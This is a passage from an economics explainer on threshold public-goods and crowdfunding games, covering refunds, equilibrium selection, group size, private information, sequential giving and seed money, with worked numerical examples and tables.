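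Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of contributors the project needs, and *c* the contribution as a fraction of what the project is worth to each person. People leave their choice to chance only if giving and not giving are equally good. Without a refund, giving costs *c* for certain and makes a difference only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others give. In equilibrium the two must balance:

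Pr(exactly *k* − 1 others give) = *c*.

With a refund, a person who gives pays only when at least *k* − 1 others do so too. The condition becomes

Pr(exactly *k* − 1 others give) = *c* × Pr(at least *k* − 1 others give).

Dividing both sides by the last probability shows how the refund changes the decision. Without a refund, a contributor compares the cost with the chance of being pivotal, whereas with one, they compare it with the chance of being pivotal given that the project will go ahead if they give. This second chance is at least as high because it excludes the cases where the project fails and the contributor gets the money back.

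With five people and three contributors needed, the chance that exactly two of the other four give is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². This chance is highest, at 37.5 percent, when *p* is one half. For a project worth $100 to each person, the table shows the equilibria in which people give with some probability between 0 and 1.

| Contribution | Rule | Probability that each person gives | Probability that the project goes ahead |
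|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | No refund | 72% | 87% |
| $24 | No refund | 28% | 13% |
| $24 | Refund | 74% | 88% |
| $50 | No refund | None exists | – |
| $50 | Refund | 54% | 57% |

At $24, the refund hardly improves on the better of the two equilibria without one. More importantly, it removes the worse one, which acts as a tipping point. Without a refund, if people think that each of the others will give with a probability below 28 percent, the risk of wasting $24 outweighs the chance of being pivotal, and nobody gives. If they think the probability is somewhat above 28 percent, giving becomes worthwhile and participation rises towards 72 percent.

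With a refund, giving is the better choice whenever each of the others gives with a positive probability below 74 percent. But if that probability is only 1 percent, a pledge is worth between 4 and 5 cents to the person making it, and the trouble of pledging could easily outweigh that.

The refund matters much more when the contribution is $50. Without a refund, no symmetric mixed equilibrium exists, because the chance of being pivotal is at most 37.5 percent, which is too low to justify risking half the project's value. With a refund, the project goes ahead more often than not.

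If the project needs everyone to contribute, the tipping point without a refund is very high. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, give it as *p* = *c*^(1/(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of people and *c* is each person's cost as a share of their benefit. For ten people who would each pay $24 for a benefit of $100, the tipping point is 85 percent, so each should give only if the others each seem at least 85 percent likely to give. A refund removes the tipping point. As Bolle (2014) observed in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, a person whose contribution is essential loses nothing by contributing for certain, since the money comes back whenever someone else fails to contribute.

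Bolle drew the stronger conclusion that requiring everyone to contribute may be better, even when fewer contributions would cover the cost. In his example, six people can each pay 1 towards a project worth 2.8 to each of them, with no refund. If the project needs two contributors, it has a 59 percent chance of going ahead in the better mixed equilibrium. If it needs three or four, no mixed equilibrium exists. If it needs five, the chance is 85 percent, and if it needs all six, the project is certain to go ahead.

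The comparison is uneven because Bolle used the equilibrium in which everybody gives for a threshold of six, but mixed equilibria for lower thresholds. The game that needs all six people to give also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each person's expected gain is zero, and a failure equilibrium, in which nobody gives.

Bolle applied the argument to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that would take effect only once 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. He thought a threshold close to 100 percent would have been better, because no large polluter could then have relied on the others to bring the treaty into effect. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, which still took effect in 2005. If the United States had also refused under Bolle's threshold, the treaty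 would never have taken effect.

### Larger groups

Adding people to the group while keeping the number of contributors needed fixed gives the project more potential supporters, but it also makes each of them less likely to give. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that without a refund the second effect is stronger, so the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium falls as the group grows. They showed that the same is true with a refund, at least when the contribution is small enough relative to the benefit.

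Their equations give the following probabilities of success for a project that needs three contributions of $24 and is worth $100 to each person.

| Group size | No refund, better equilibrium | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 88% |
| 10 | 69% | 75% |
| Very large | 52% | 64% |

The refund makes a bigger difference in large groups, where people have more reason to doubt that enough others will contribute. Even with a refund, a project that needs only three contributors out of thousands of people fails about a third of the time, although each of them would gladly contribute if they knew that exactly two others would.

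Palfrey and Rosenthal wrote that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups. Nöldeke and Peña qualified this. Each person's probability of giving does fall towards zero as the group grows. But if the number of contributors needed stays fixed and the contribution is cheap enough, the expected number of contributors doesn't fall towards zero, and the project keeps a reasonable chance of being funded.

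Prospects are worse when the threshold grows with the group, as when a town twice the size needs a playground twice the size. Suppose the project always needs contributions from 60 percent of the group. Without a refund, a symmetric mixed equilibrium with contributions of $24 still exists when six people out of ten must give, but not when nine out of fifteen must, because the chance that exactly eight of the other fourteen contribute is never more than about 21 percent.

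With a refund, a mixed equilibrium exists at any group size, but it is of little use in a large group. If 300 of 500 people must give, each gives with a probability of about 54 percent, so about 270 people give on average, and the chance of reaching 300 is less than 1 percent. A large group that needs most of its members to contribute must therefore have some way to tell people who should.

### Why counting equilibria does not give the odds

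In the game with a refund where all ten people must pledge, pledging never leaves anyone worse off, and it leaves each person better off if the other nine pledge. Ten people who noticed this would all pledge, even though the game has 1,013 equilibria in which the project fails and only one in which it is funded. The odds against funding are therefore not necessarily a thousand to one.

The count also depends on details that should not matter. If the three families can pledge only whole numbers, the playground game with a refund has 51 funding equilibria and 301 failure equilibria. If they can also pledge halves, the numbers rise to 176 and 1,826. The ratio of failure equilibria to funding equilibria therefore rises from about 6 to more than 10, but it is hard to believe that letting families pledge amounts like 7.5 makes the playground less likely to be built.

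The number of equilibria of each kind does not predict how people actually behave either. In *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, Spiller and Bolle (2017) had groups of four play threshold games without refunds. When the project needed all four players and they did not randomize, the game had one equilibrium in which the project was funded and one in which it failed. Yet average contribution rates ranged from 72 to 97 percent across four versions of the experiment. Because the project needs all four contributions, its success rate can be much lower. If the players choose independently, all four contribute only 27 percent of the time at a contribution rate of 72 percent, and 89 percent of the time at a rate of 97 percent.

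Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, found in new experiments that a refund increased efficiency when people had little money relative to the threshold, but not when they had plenty. They argued that a refund helps only if, without one, a substantial number of groups would drift towards giving nothing. This benefit could not be predicted by treating the share of equilibria in which a project is funded as its chance of being funded. A refund adds equilibria in which the project fails and none in which it is funded, so that method would imply that a refund never helps and often does harm.

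## Theory: which equilibrium to expect, and what private information changes

A refund adds equilibria in which a worthwhile project fails, but people may have good reasons to avoid them. Game theorists use extra conditions, called refinements, to set aside Nash equilibria that depend on implausible choices. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, when contributors get their money back after a failure, any project worth more than it costs is funded in every equilibrium that satisfies one such refinement.

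### Two people and a streetlight

Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to Bob and 0.6 to Sally. Each can pledge any amount, and both get their money back if the total is below 1. If neither pledges more than 0.4, the light goes unfunded and neither can gain by changing only their own pledge, so every such pair of pledges is a failure equilibrium.

A choice is weakly dominated if another choice is never worse and is sometimes better. For Bob, any pledge of 0.6 or more is weakly dominated by a pledge of 0.5. The larger pledge never leaves him better off, while a pledge of 0.5 leaves him 0.1 better off if the light goes up and costs him nothing if it does not.

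Sally can work this out, so she expects Bob to pledge less than 0.6. A pledge of 0.4 or less from her can then never complete the collection, so it always leaves her with 0. A pledge of 0.5 also leaves her with 0 if Bob gives too little, but it earns her 0.1 if he pledges at least 0.5. She should therefore pledge more than 0.4, and so should he. This rules out every failure equilibrium. The remaining equilibria are pairs of pledges between 0.4 and 0.6 that add up to exactly 1.

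The second step requires the refund. Without it, Sally would lose 0.5 by pledging 0.5 when Bob pledges nothing, so a pledge of 0 would no longer be weakly dominated.

### Mistakes

With more than two people, removing weakly dominated pledges does not always eliminate failure equilibria. In the playground example, where the cost is 25 and the values are 5, 10 and 20, pledges of (0, 5, 15) are a failure equilibrium. None of these pledges is weakly dominated, even after each family rules out overpayment by the others.

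Bagnoli and Lipman therefore added a second condition, perfection. In a perfect equilibrium, each person's choice is still the best one when there is a tiny chance that others will make mistakes, or "trembles". At (0, 5, 15), the Coles could pledge 19 instead of 15. The playground would then go ahead if either of the other families mistakenly added 1 to its pledge. If the Coles stay at 15, the others must add 5 between them. Neither family will pledge as much as the playground is worth to it, so both must make a mistake at once. If each family errs one time in a hundred, pledging 19 is worth about 0.02 to the Coles, and pledging 15 at most 0.0005. So they should pledge more, which means the failure equilibrium at (0, 5, 15) is not perfect.

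Perfection alone would not be enough either, because it allows any kind of mistake. Suppose Bob and Sally both plan to pledge nothing, and the most likely mistake for each is to pledge 1 and pay for the whole light. Sally then does best to pledge nothing, because Bob's mistake would give her a free light, so (0, 0) is a perfect equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on Bob being more likely to pay 1 for a light worth 0.6 to him than to make some smaller mistake. Bagnoli and Lipman considered this implausible, so they first removed weakly dominated choices and then allowed only the remaining choices as mistakes. They called an equilibrium that survives both steps an "undominated perfect equilibrium".

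Bagnoli and Lipman also proved that the undominated perfect equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes in the core, the set of outcomes that no group of people could improve on by breaking away and using only their own money. For the playground, these are the ways of splitting the cost of 25 in which no family pays more than the playground is worth to it and no family receives money. A family that had to pay more would do better alone. If the Adlers were paid to take part, the Bakers and Coles could build the playground without them and keep that money. The refinement therefore rules out failure but doesn't determine how the families split the cost.

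### Several streetlights

The theorem applies to a single project of fixed size. If a collector builds as many streetlights as the money allows, there may be no equilibrium in which contributors pay for all the lights worth having. Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy was to collect in rounds. In each round, the collector asks for enough money for one more light, and if the pledges fall short, returns them and stops. A small cut in one person's pledge can then prevent a whole light from being built, as in the game with one light.

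Collecting pledges in rounds creates a new difficulty, because paying more for the first light than it is worth to you may no longer be foolish. Suppose the first light is worth 0.8 to each of two people and the second is worth 0.7, and the lights cost 1 and 1.1. Someone who pays 1 for the first light and 0.45 for the second pays 1.45 in total for lights worth 1.5 to them. A pledge of 1 in the first round is therefore not weakly dominated, so the theory must allow for someone pledging that much by mistake. Each person can then justify pledging nothing, because there is a small chance that the other will pay for the whole first light.

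To rule this out, Bagnoli and Lipman had to repeatedly remove dominated choices and then require each remaining choice to be best against every possible pattern of small mistakes, rather than just one. Donors seem unlikely to reason this way.

### What the argument takes for granted

Even with one light, Sally has to trust that Bob will not overpay. She also has to care about the possibility that Bob will pledge something, which she may consider remote. If she is certain that he will pledge nothing, a pledge of 0.5 is no better for her than a pledge of 0. If pledging takes any effort, it is worse, and the argument against pledging nothing fails.

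The two of them could also follow all of this advice and still fail, because nothing in the game determines which split of the cost they should choose. If each independently picked a pledge at random between 0.4 and 0.6, then half the time the total would fall short of 1. The theorem avoids this problem by considering only equilibria, in which each person correctly expects the other's pledge.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledged that this might limit the theorem's use, but noted that the funding equilibria would still exist with a small amount of uncertainty. The assumption may be nearly true of neighbours who have discussed a playground for months, but it is far from true of an online campaign's backers, who are mostly strangers.

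### Ten people with private values

Suppose ten residents want a workshop that costs 3. Its value to each resident is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and only that resident knows it. The organiser asks each resident for 0.3, goes ahead only if all ten pledge, and otherwise returns the money.

Under this rule, nobody can free-ride or lose money on a failed collection, so everyone who values the workshop at more than 0.3 should pledge, whatever they expect the others to do. The ten people's values add up to 5 on average, and their total exceeds the workshop's cost about 99 percent of the time. But the chance that all ten have values of at least 0.3 is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent.

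These failures result from the rule and from private information, not from pessimism. The rule lets whoever values the workshop least block it, and the organiser can't offer that person a lower price without knowing who it is.

The obvious remedy is to require fewer people and charge each of them more. If the workshop needs *k* people, each pays *q* = 3/*k*. A resident now has a reason to hold back, because *k* others may pledge anyway. In equilibrium, residents pledge if their value is above some cutoff *a*, and someone whose value is exactly *a* is indifferent between pledging and holding back:

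*a* × Pr(exactly *k* − 1 others pledge) = *q* × Pr(at least *k* − 1 others pledge).

As in the earlier game with a refund, the benefit of being pivotal must equal the expected payment. The table gives the results for different values of *k*. The last column shows what would happen if people pledged whenever they valued the workshop at more than the price, as they do when all ten must pay.

| People needed | Price | Lowest value at which anyone pledges | Chance of success | Chance without free-riding |
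|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 7% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 7% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 6% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1% | 22% |

Requiring seven people instead of ten more than doubles the chance of success, but only to 7 percent, because free-riding cancels most of the benefit. A resident who values the workshop at 0.5 would pay 0.43 if that were the only way to get it, but does better by not paying and hoping that seven others will.

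### Letting people choose how much to pledge

A fixed price also prevents the people who value the project most from contributing more. Under the rule that requires ten pledges of 0.3, a resident who values the workshop at 1 would be willing to pledge 0.6 to cover one missing neighbour. If the organiser accepted this, that resident's chance of getting the workshop would rise from 4 percent to 20 percent.

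Economists call a threshold game with a refund and freely chosen pledges a subscription game. *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information* (Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi, 1998) shows why the refund matters more when people's values for the project are private. In its simplest example, a project is worth either 0 or 1 to each of two people, with equal probability, and costs between 1 and 2. Suppose it costs 1.2. With a refund, there is an equilibrium in which each person pledges 0.6 if the project is worth 1 to them, so it goes ahead exactly when it is worth more than it costs. Without a refund, someone who gives 0.6 has only a 50 percent chance of getting something worth 1, and so loses 0.1 on average. The only equilibrium without randomising is then for nobody to give. If both people knew that the project was worth 1 to each of them, they could pay for it with or without a refund.

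That example is unusually favourable, because people who want the project all want it equally. Barbieri and Malueg's *Profit-Maximizing Sale of a Discrete Public Good* (2008) describes several equilibria for two people whose values can lie anywhere in a range. If the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the project costs 0.8, the paper's formulas give the following results.

| How each person pledges | When the project goes ahead | Chance of success |
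|---|---|---|
| 0.8 if the value is above 0.89, otherwise nothing | At least one value is above 0.89 | 20% |
| 0.4 if the value is at least 0.4, otherwise nothing | Both values are at least 0.4 | 36% |
| Half the value plus 0.1 if the value is at least 0.2, otherwise nothing | The values add up to at least 1.2 | 32% |

The project is worth its cost 68 percent of the time, but even in the best of these equilibria it goes unfunded in almost half of those cases. In the third equilibrium, each person pledges less than their value to save money if the other turns out to be generous, and sometimes the two pledges together don't cover the cost.

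Bagnoli and Lipman's reasoning doesn't resolve this. When Sally knew that the light was worth 0.6 to Bob, she could be sure he would never pay for all of it, so pledging nothing was pointless. Here, the other person might value the project at 0.95 and pay the whole 0.8. Pledging nothing is now a reasonable gamble, so it is not weakly dominated.

Some of the loss is unavoidable under any rule, because people must have a reason to reveal what they would pay. But Barbieri and Malueg report that, with values uniform between 0 and 1 and a cost below 1, every symmetric equilibrium of the subscription game is inefficient even after allowing for this, meaning that some other rule could make people better off without needing to know their values.

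An organiser who keeps any surplus has a further reason to let good projects fail. Barbieri and Malueg showed that a subscription game can earn a seller as much as any other selling method if the seller sets the right target. In the example, a profit-seeking organiser whose cost is 0.8 would set a target of 1.1. In the third kind of equilibrium, the people who want the project most would then each pledge 0.1 more, which leaves the organiser a larger surplus when the project goes ahead. But two such pledges rise by only 0.2 in total while the target rises by 0.3, so the chance of success would fall from 32 to 18 percent.

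### When nobody knows the target

People do not always know how much a project needs. Neighbours who petition for a traffic signal cannot tell how many signatures will persuade the city, and a construction project may cost more than the first estimate.

Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the assurance problem while leaving free-riding in place. In Barbieri and Malueg (2009), *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, the cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 up to some maximum, and people receive refunds if their pledges do not cover it. Suppose the maximum is 2 and two people have private values that are uniform between 0 and 1. If the other person pledges *K* on average, someone with value *v* who pledges *x* expects to gain

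(*v* − *x*)(*x* + *K*)/2.

The best pledge is (*v* − *K*)/2, or nothing if *v* is below *K*. If the other person never pledges, the best pledge is half of one's value, because even a small sum might be enough. So nobody pledging is not an equilibrium. The game has a single equilibrium, in which each person pledges about 0.17 on average. Barbieri and Malueg proved that the equilibrium is unique for any number of people when the cost is uniform in this way.

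Even in that equilibrium, the project goes ahead only 17 percent of the time, when it should go ahead 50 percent of the time. Each person pledges less when the other is likely to pledge more, much as the library's donors did. Private information isn't the main cause. If both people were known to value the project at 0.5, each would pledge 0.167, but if each privately valued it at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, the average pledge would be higher, at 0.2.

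This solution to the assurance problem works only if a very small sum might be enough. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, studied fixed contributions without refunds. In that setting, uncertainty about the threshold can either help or hurt. Suppose a project is worth $100 to each person and everyone knows that it needs three contributors. Then there is an equilibrium in which exactly three people give, whether each contribution is $20 or $60.

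Suppose the project needs two, three or four contributors, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. If the contribution is $20, a fourth person is willing to join the first three, because a 25 percent chance of being decisive is worth $25. If the contribution is $60, nobody gives in equilibrium, because no contributor's chance of being decisive can exceed 50 percent, which is worth at most $50. Uncertainty therefore raises giving when the project is worth a lot relative to the contribution and lowers it when the project is worth less. McBride found moderate support for this pattern in a laboratory test. Subjects contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be decisive, but they did not choose the contributions that would have earned them the most given their beliefs.

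### Why large groups find it harder

The ten residents failed to fund the workshop because their organiser had to treat them all alike. Two results from around 1990 show that, under broad conditions, no voluntary rule can overcome the problem in a large group, even if the organiser asks people what the project is worth to them and sets their payments accordingly.

Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that wants to build a polluting plant and must compensate the residents. Each resident can veto the plant, and only they know how much it would harm them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. They proved that, if people's values are private and independent, the probability that the group makes an efficient decision to go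 ahead falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

The reason is that people in a large group are rarely pivotal. Suppose a project costs 50 and a group has 100 members. Each member independently values the project at 1 with a probability of 60 percent and at 0 otherwise. An efficient rule would build the project whenever at least 50 people value it. Someone who values it can claim not to, but this would stop the project only if exactly 49 of the other 99 people value it, which has a probability of about 0.9 percent. A rule that gets people to answer honestly can therefore charge that person no more than about 0.009 on average. It cannot charge people who don't value the project anything, since the project is worth nothing to them. The whole group would therefore contribute at most about 0.5 on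 average towards a cost of 50.

To collect more, the organiser has to make dishonesty riskier, and can only do that by sometimes cancelling a project that is worth building. In a larger group each person has even less effect on the outcome, so the organiser has to cancel worthwhile projects more often. This problem remains even if nobody is pessimistic and nobody loses money when a collection fails.

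Both results assume that the organiser and the participants agree on how likely different values are. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studied a profit-seeking firm that has no such information and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Many rules achieve that, including never building, so Kambhampati had the firm compare them by their second-worst case, then the third-worst, and so on. He proved that this leaves a single best rule. For a project that costs 5 and a group of ten people who each value it at either 0 or 1, his formula gives the following chances that the firm will build.

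| People who value the project | Net value | Chance that the firm builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0 or less | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 2% |
| 7 | 2 | 8% |
| 8 | 3 | 22% |
| 9 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 100% |

The firm limits how often it builds in the middle rows of the table so that it can charge more in the bottom rows. If it always built when nine people valued the project, then no one would be pivotal when ten did, and it could not charge any of them. In larger groups, if the cost per person stays at 0.5, the firm builds only when almost everyone values the project. If 90 people in a group of 100 value it, the chance that the firm builds is less than 0.1 percent.

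This result is about one cautious, profit-seeking firm, so a charity with other aims might do better. But Kambhampati's firm faces the same obstacle as in the earlier results, which is that people who are not pivotal have no reason to admit they would pay. This is true even though the participants in his model need no beliefs about each other.

### How quickly the requirement grows

These bleak results assume that the cost grows in proportion to the size of the group, which is not true of many projects. For example, a city ten times larger does not need ten times as many people to organise a festival.

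Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, asked how fast the required number of participants can grow before a group fails. In their model, a project succeeds if at least *m* of a group's *n* members take part, and every member then gains the same amount, *v*. The cost of taking part varies between 0 and 1 across members, and each member knows only their own. Those who take part lose this cost if the project fails.

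They found that the dividing line is *n*^(2/3), which quadruples when the group becomes eight times larger. If *m* grows more slowly, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of success approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If *m* grows faster, nobody takes part in any symmetric equilibrium once the group is large enough.

The bound *n*^(2/3) comes from comparing the share of members willing to take part with the share the project needs. When about *m* people take part, the exact number typically varies by roughly √*m*, so the chance that one more person makes the difference is at best on the order of 1/√*m*. Members take part only if their cost is less than *v* times that chance, so the share who are willing is also on the order of 1/√*m*. The project needs a share of *m*/*n*. For a large group to have enough willing members, *m*/*n* must therefore be small compared with 1/√*m*,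 so *m* must be small compared with *n*^(2/3).

This seems to contradict Nöldeke and Peña, who found that larger groups do worse when the number of contributors needed stays fixed. In one of their examples, a project needs six contributors, and contributing costs each person a fifth of what the project is worth to them. Nobody contributes if the group has more than 22 people. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, at least six people would almost certainly contribute if the group were large enough.

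The two models differ in whether anyone can help at almost no cost. Nöldeke and Peña gave everyone the same cost, so extra people only make each person less likely to be pivotal. Battaglini and Palfrey assumed that some people's costs are close to zero. A larger group contains more of these people, who will help even when their chance of being pivotal is very small. This assumption seems reasonable for signing a petition, but less so for a campaign that asks everyone for $50, unless a few people hardly notice the money.

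The optimistic half of the result also concerns only the best equilibrium, since it is still an equilibrium for nobody to take part.

### What an organiser can add

Battaglini and Palfrey then added an organiser who can communicate with the group's members but cannot force or pay them to help. They showed that a simple procedure is close to the best such an organiser can do in a large group. The organiser asks who is willing to help. If fewer than *m* people volunteer, nobody does anything. Otherwise, the organiser picks *m* of the volunteers at random and the rest do nothing.

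The first part of this procedure resembles a refund. The second part goes further, since nobody contributes once the project has enough people. The people the organiser picks are willing to contribute because each is pivotal, meaning the project would fail without them.

In very large groups, the dividing line is *n*^(2/3) with or without the organiser, but in groups of realistic size the organiser makes a big difference. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, *v* is 0.8, costs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of people needed is 0.2 × *n*^0.85. That is about 18 people in a group of 200 and about 500 in a group of 10,000. Nobody takes part in any group of 200 or more without an organiser, while with one the chance of success is still above 20 percent in groups of more than 10,000.

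An organiser with more power could do better still. Suppose a project needs help from three of ten people and is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. The group could agree in advance to draw three names at random. Even someone whose cost of helping is 1 would agree, since a 30 percent chance of being drawn costs only 0.3 on average. But anyone whose cost is above 0.5 would refuse to help once drawn, so the lottery works only if the group can enforce the agreement. Battaglini and Palfrey concluded that very large societies need governments that can compel people to contribute to public goods whose requirements grow quickly with population.

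In all of these models, people decide at the same moment. In Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, members can commit at different times, but they lose something by delaying. People can wait to see whether others will do the work, but whenever someone commits, those who are still undecided learn that success has become more likely. A group of limited size always has some chance of succeeding and some chance that commitments will stop suddenly before it reaches its goal. In a very large group, the outcome is almost certain in advance and depends on how quickly the number of people needed grows with the size of the group. The group either succeeds almost immediately, with hardly anyone contributing unnecessarily, or fails.

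## Theory: giving in sequence, seed money and visible progress

Benjamin Franklin advised fund-raisers to start with the people they knew would give, and then to show the undecided a list of those who had given. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas quote this advice in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), and crowdfunding sites do something similar by publishing a running total. But in theory, letting people see earlier gifts can either raise or lower the total given. The effect depends on whether the project needs a minimum sum, whether early givers can get their money back, and what people know about each other and the project.

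### Committing to give little

Suppose only two neighbours, Ann and Bob, use the village library. As in the earlier example, money is in hundreds of dollars, *b* is 8 for Ann and 5 for Bob, and the library is useful at any size. If they give at the same time, Ann gives 8 and Bob gives nothing. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) examines what happens if one person gives first, the other sees the gift, and the first giver cannot add to it later.

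If Bob goes first, he gives nothing and Ann gives 8, the same result as before. If Ann goes first, she can give nothing, and Bob will then give 5. She prefers this because she is about $424 better off with a library of 5 that Bob pays for than with a library of 8 that she pays for herself. Bob ends up about $735 worse off, and the library is more than a third smaller.

Ann cannot do this when they give at the same time. She would want to add to a fund of 5, so Bob can leave the giving to her. Going first helps her only because her decision is final. Backers who can raise their pledges until the deadline cannot commit in this way.

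Ann still pays for the library if Bob cares much less about it than she does. With this payoff formula, Varian's cutoff is about 37 percent of Ann's *b*, so she gives 8 if Bob's *b* is below 2.94 and nothing if it is higher. Varian also considered an auction for the right to go first. Bob, who cares less about the library, would win because he would bid up to $735 and Ann up to $424. The library's size would stay at 8.

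Varian proved that giving in sequence never raises more than giving at the same time when two givers know each other's tastes and incomes and both goods are normal. Bob and Sally, with $1,000 each, raised $400 by giving at the same time. If Bob goes first, he gives nothing and Sally gives $333.

Free-riding is riskier for an early giver who does not know what the other will do. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's *b* is equally likely to be 5 or 1. If she gives nothing, she gets about $644 of benefit from the library on average, but if she gives 8, she gets about $864 after paying. So she pays for the whole library. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) shows that when people's values are private, the expected total can even be higher when people give in sequence than when they all give at once.

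Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested Varian's game in the laboratory in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009). They found, as he predicted, that people gave less in total when they gave in sequence than when they gave at the same time. But second givers sometimes resented a low first gift and punished it by giving less than would have been best for themselves. First givers therefore gave more than the theory predicts and gained no advantage from going first. In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), subjects who could choose when to give avoided the order in which the keener person commits to a low gift.

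### Taking turns

People have a different reason to hold back when a project is useless until it is finished. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns adding money to such a project and cannot recover what they have paid. The game has a single equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete a project worth more than it costs.

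Suppose the finished project is worth $100 to Bob and $100 to Sally. Each turn of delay makes whatever they would get worth 10 percent less, and one large payment is very slightly more of a burden than two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. If it is Sally's turn and no more than $10 is missing, she pays it, because waiting a turn for Bob to pay would reduce the project's value to her by $10. If more is missing, she would rather reduce the gap to $10 and let Bob finish.

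She will pay up to about $17 for this. If it takes more, she would rather contribute just enough to leave Bob to pay the $17. Working backwards, we find that the most either will pay is about $10 on the last turn, $17 on the turn before, then $14, $11 and so on. These payments never add up to more than $100, however many turns there are.

Bob and Sally therefore never start a project that costs $150, although it is worth $200 to them together. If Bob opened with $75, he couldn't get that money back, and finishing the project would still be worth $100 to him. Sally could then leave him to pay about half of the remaining $75, so he would end up paying a total of about $114, more than the project is worth to him.

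Admati and Perry found that the outcome is efficient in a subscription game, where the partners pay only once their pledges cover the cost. If Bob pledges $75 under this rule, he still has to pay it when the project goes ahead, so he would add at most $25 more. Sally can no longer count on him to cover most of the gap. She needs to pledge at least $50, which is well below what the project is worth to her.

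When the three families pledged for their playground simultaneously, the refund added equilibria in which the playground goes unfunded. But a refund can help people avoid failure if they take turns and know how much the project is worth to each other, because each can pledge generously without losing the money if the project fails, then wait for the others to respond.

### Many small steps

Partners who cannot get their money back may still succeed if they give a little at a time. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews model a project to which any number of people can give any amount in each period. People know each other's preferences but see only the running total, and no one can take a gift back. Marx and Matthews showed that if people are patient, have similar preferences and have enough periods in which to give,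 there are equilibria in which they complete the project or come very close.

This can work in the linear game, where every token given pays 0.4 to each of four players. Suppose each player has 100 tokens, there is no fixed last round, and players value later payoffs almost as much as immediate ones. In each round, every player gives 40 percent of their remaining tokens, so they give 40, then 24, then 14.4 and so on. If the running total ever falls behind this schedule, everyone stops giving for good.

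A player who withholds the first 40 tokens saves a net 24, because those tokens would have brought back only 16. But that player also loses a gain of 36 from the later rounds, in which each of the four players would have given another 60 tokens and received 96 back. The same comparison holds in each later round with smaller numbers, so keeping to the schedule is an equilibrium.

The steps have to be gradual, because players can punish each other only by withholding later gifts. If the schedule called for 60 tokens in the first round, a player who withheld them would save 36 and lose only 24 in later rounds. The schedule would also fail if players knew which round was the last, because nobody would give in that round, and therefore nobody would give in the one before. Marx and Matthews allowed for an extra benefit when the project is complete, which can give people a reason to make the last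 gifts.

The threat to stop giving is credible because nobody in the linear game gains by giving alone. In Admati and Perry's game, by contrast, a partner closes a small enough gap whatever the other has done before. Since giving alone brings no gain in the linear game, it is also possible that nobody will start. Repetition therefore adds an assurance problem to that game, because a player who expects the others to give nothing now has an additional reason to give nothing.

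### Seed money

Charities often need a minimum sum before they can do anything useful, such as opening a clinic. In *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (1998), Andreoni argued that zero giving can then be an equilibrium, even for a cause that many people would support. He also argued that a large, publicly announced first gift, perhaps from a government or a wealthy donor, can remove this equilibrium. The gift need not cover the whole minimum, but it must leave a gap small enough that someone else would be willing to close it alone.

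Suppose the town offers a seed gift towards the three families' playground, which costs 25. The table shows how many failure equilibria remain when the families pledge whole numbers.

| Seed gift | Still needed | Failure equilibria, no refund | Failure equilibria, refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 23 | 1 | 130 |
| 4 | 21 | 1 | 35 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

With a seed of 5, the Coles would have to pay 20 for a playground worth 20 to them, so they have nothing to gain by acting alone. With a seed of 6, less than a quarter of the cost, they would pay the remaining 19 rather than go without the playground, so failure is no longer an equilibrium. They may not have to pay that much, since pledges of 3, 5 and 11 are also an equilibrium.

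The gift's effect depends on what the families would have pledged without it. If they were going to pledge 3, 7 and 15, a seed of 6 reduces their total pledges by 6 and adds nothing to the playground, which is complete crowding out. If they were going to pledge nothing, the same seed leads them to pledge 19. A grant can therefore replace private giving at an established charity but help a new one get started.

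Seed money is less effective when no single donor values the project highly. In the earlier campaign for $10,000, the project was worth $50 to each of 400 people, so a seed gift would have to exceed $9,950 to rule out failure in this way. If the project were worth $4,000 to one of them, any gift above $6,000 would be enough. Andreoni's argument is therefore stronger for a hospital appeal with a few rich supporters than for a crowdfunding campaign that depends on hundreds of small pledges.

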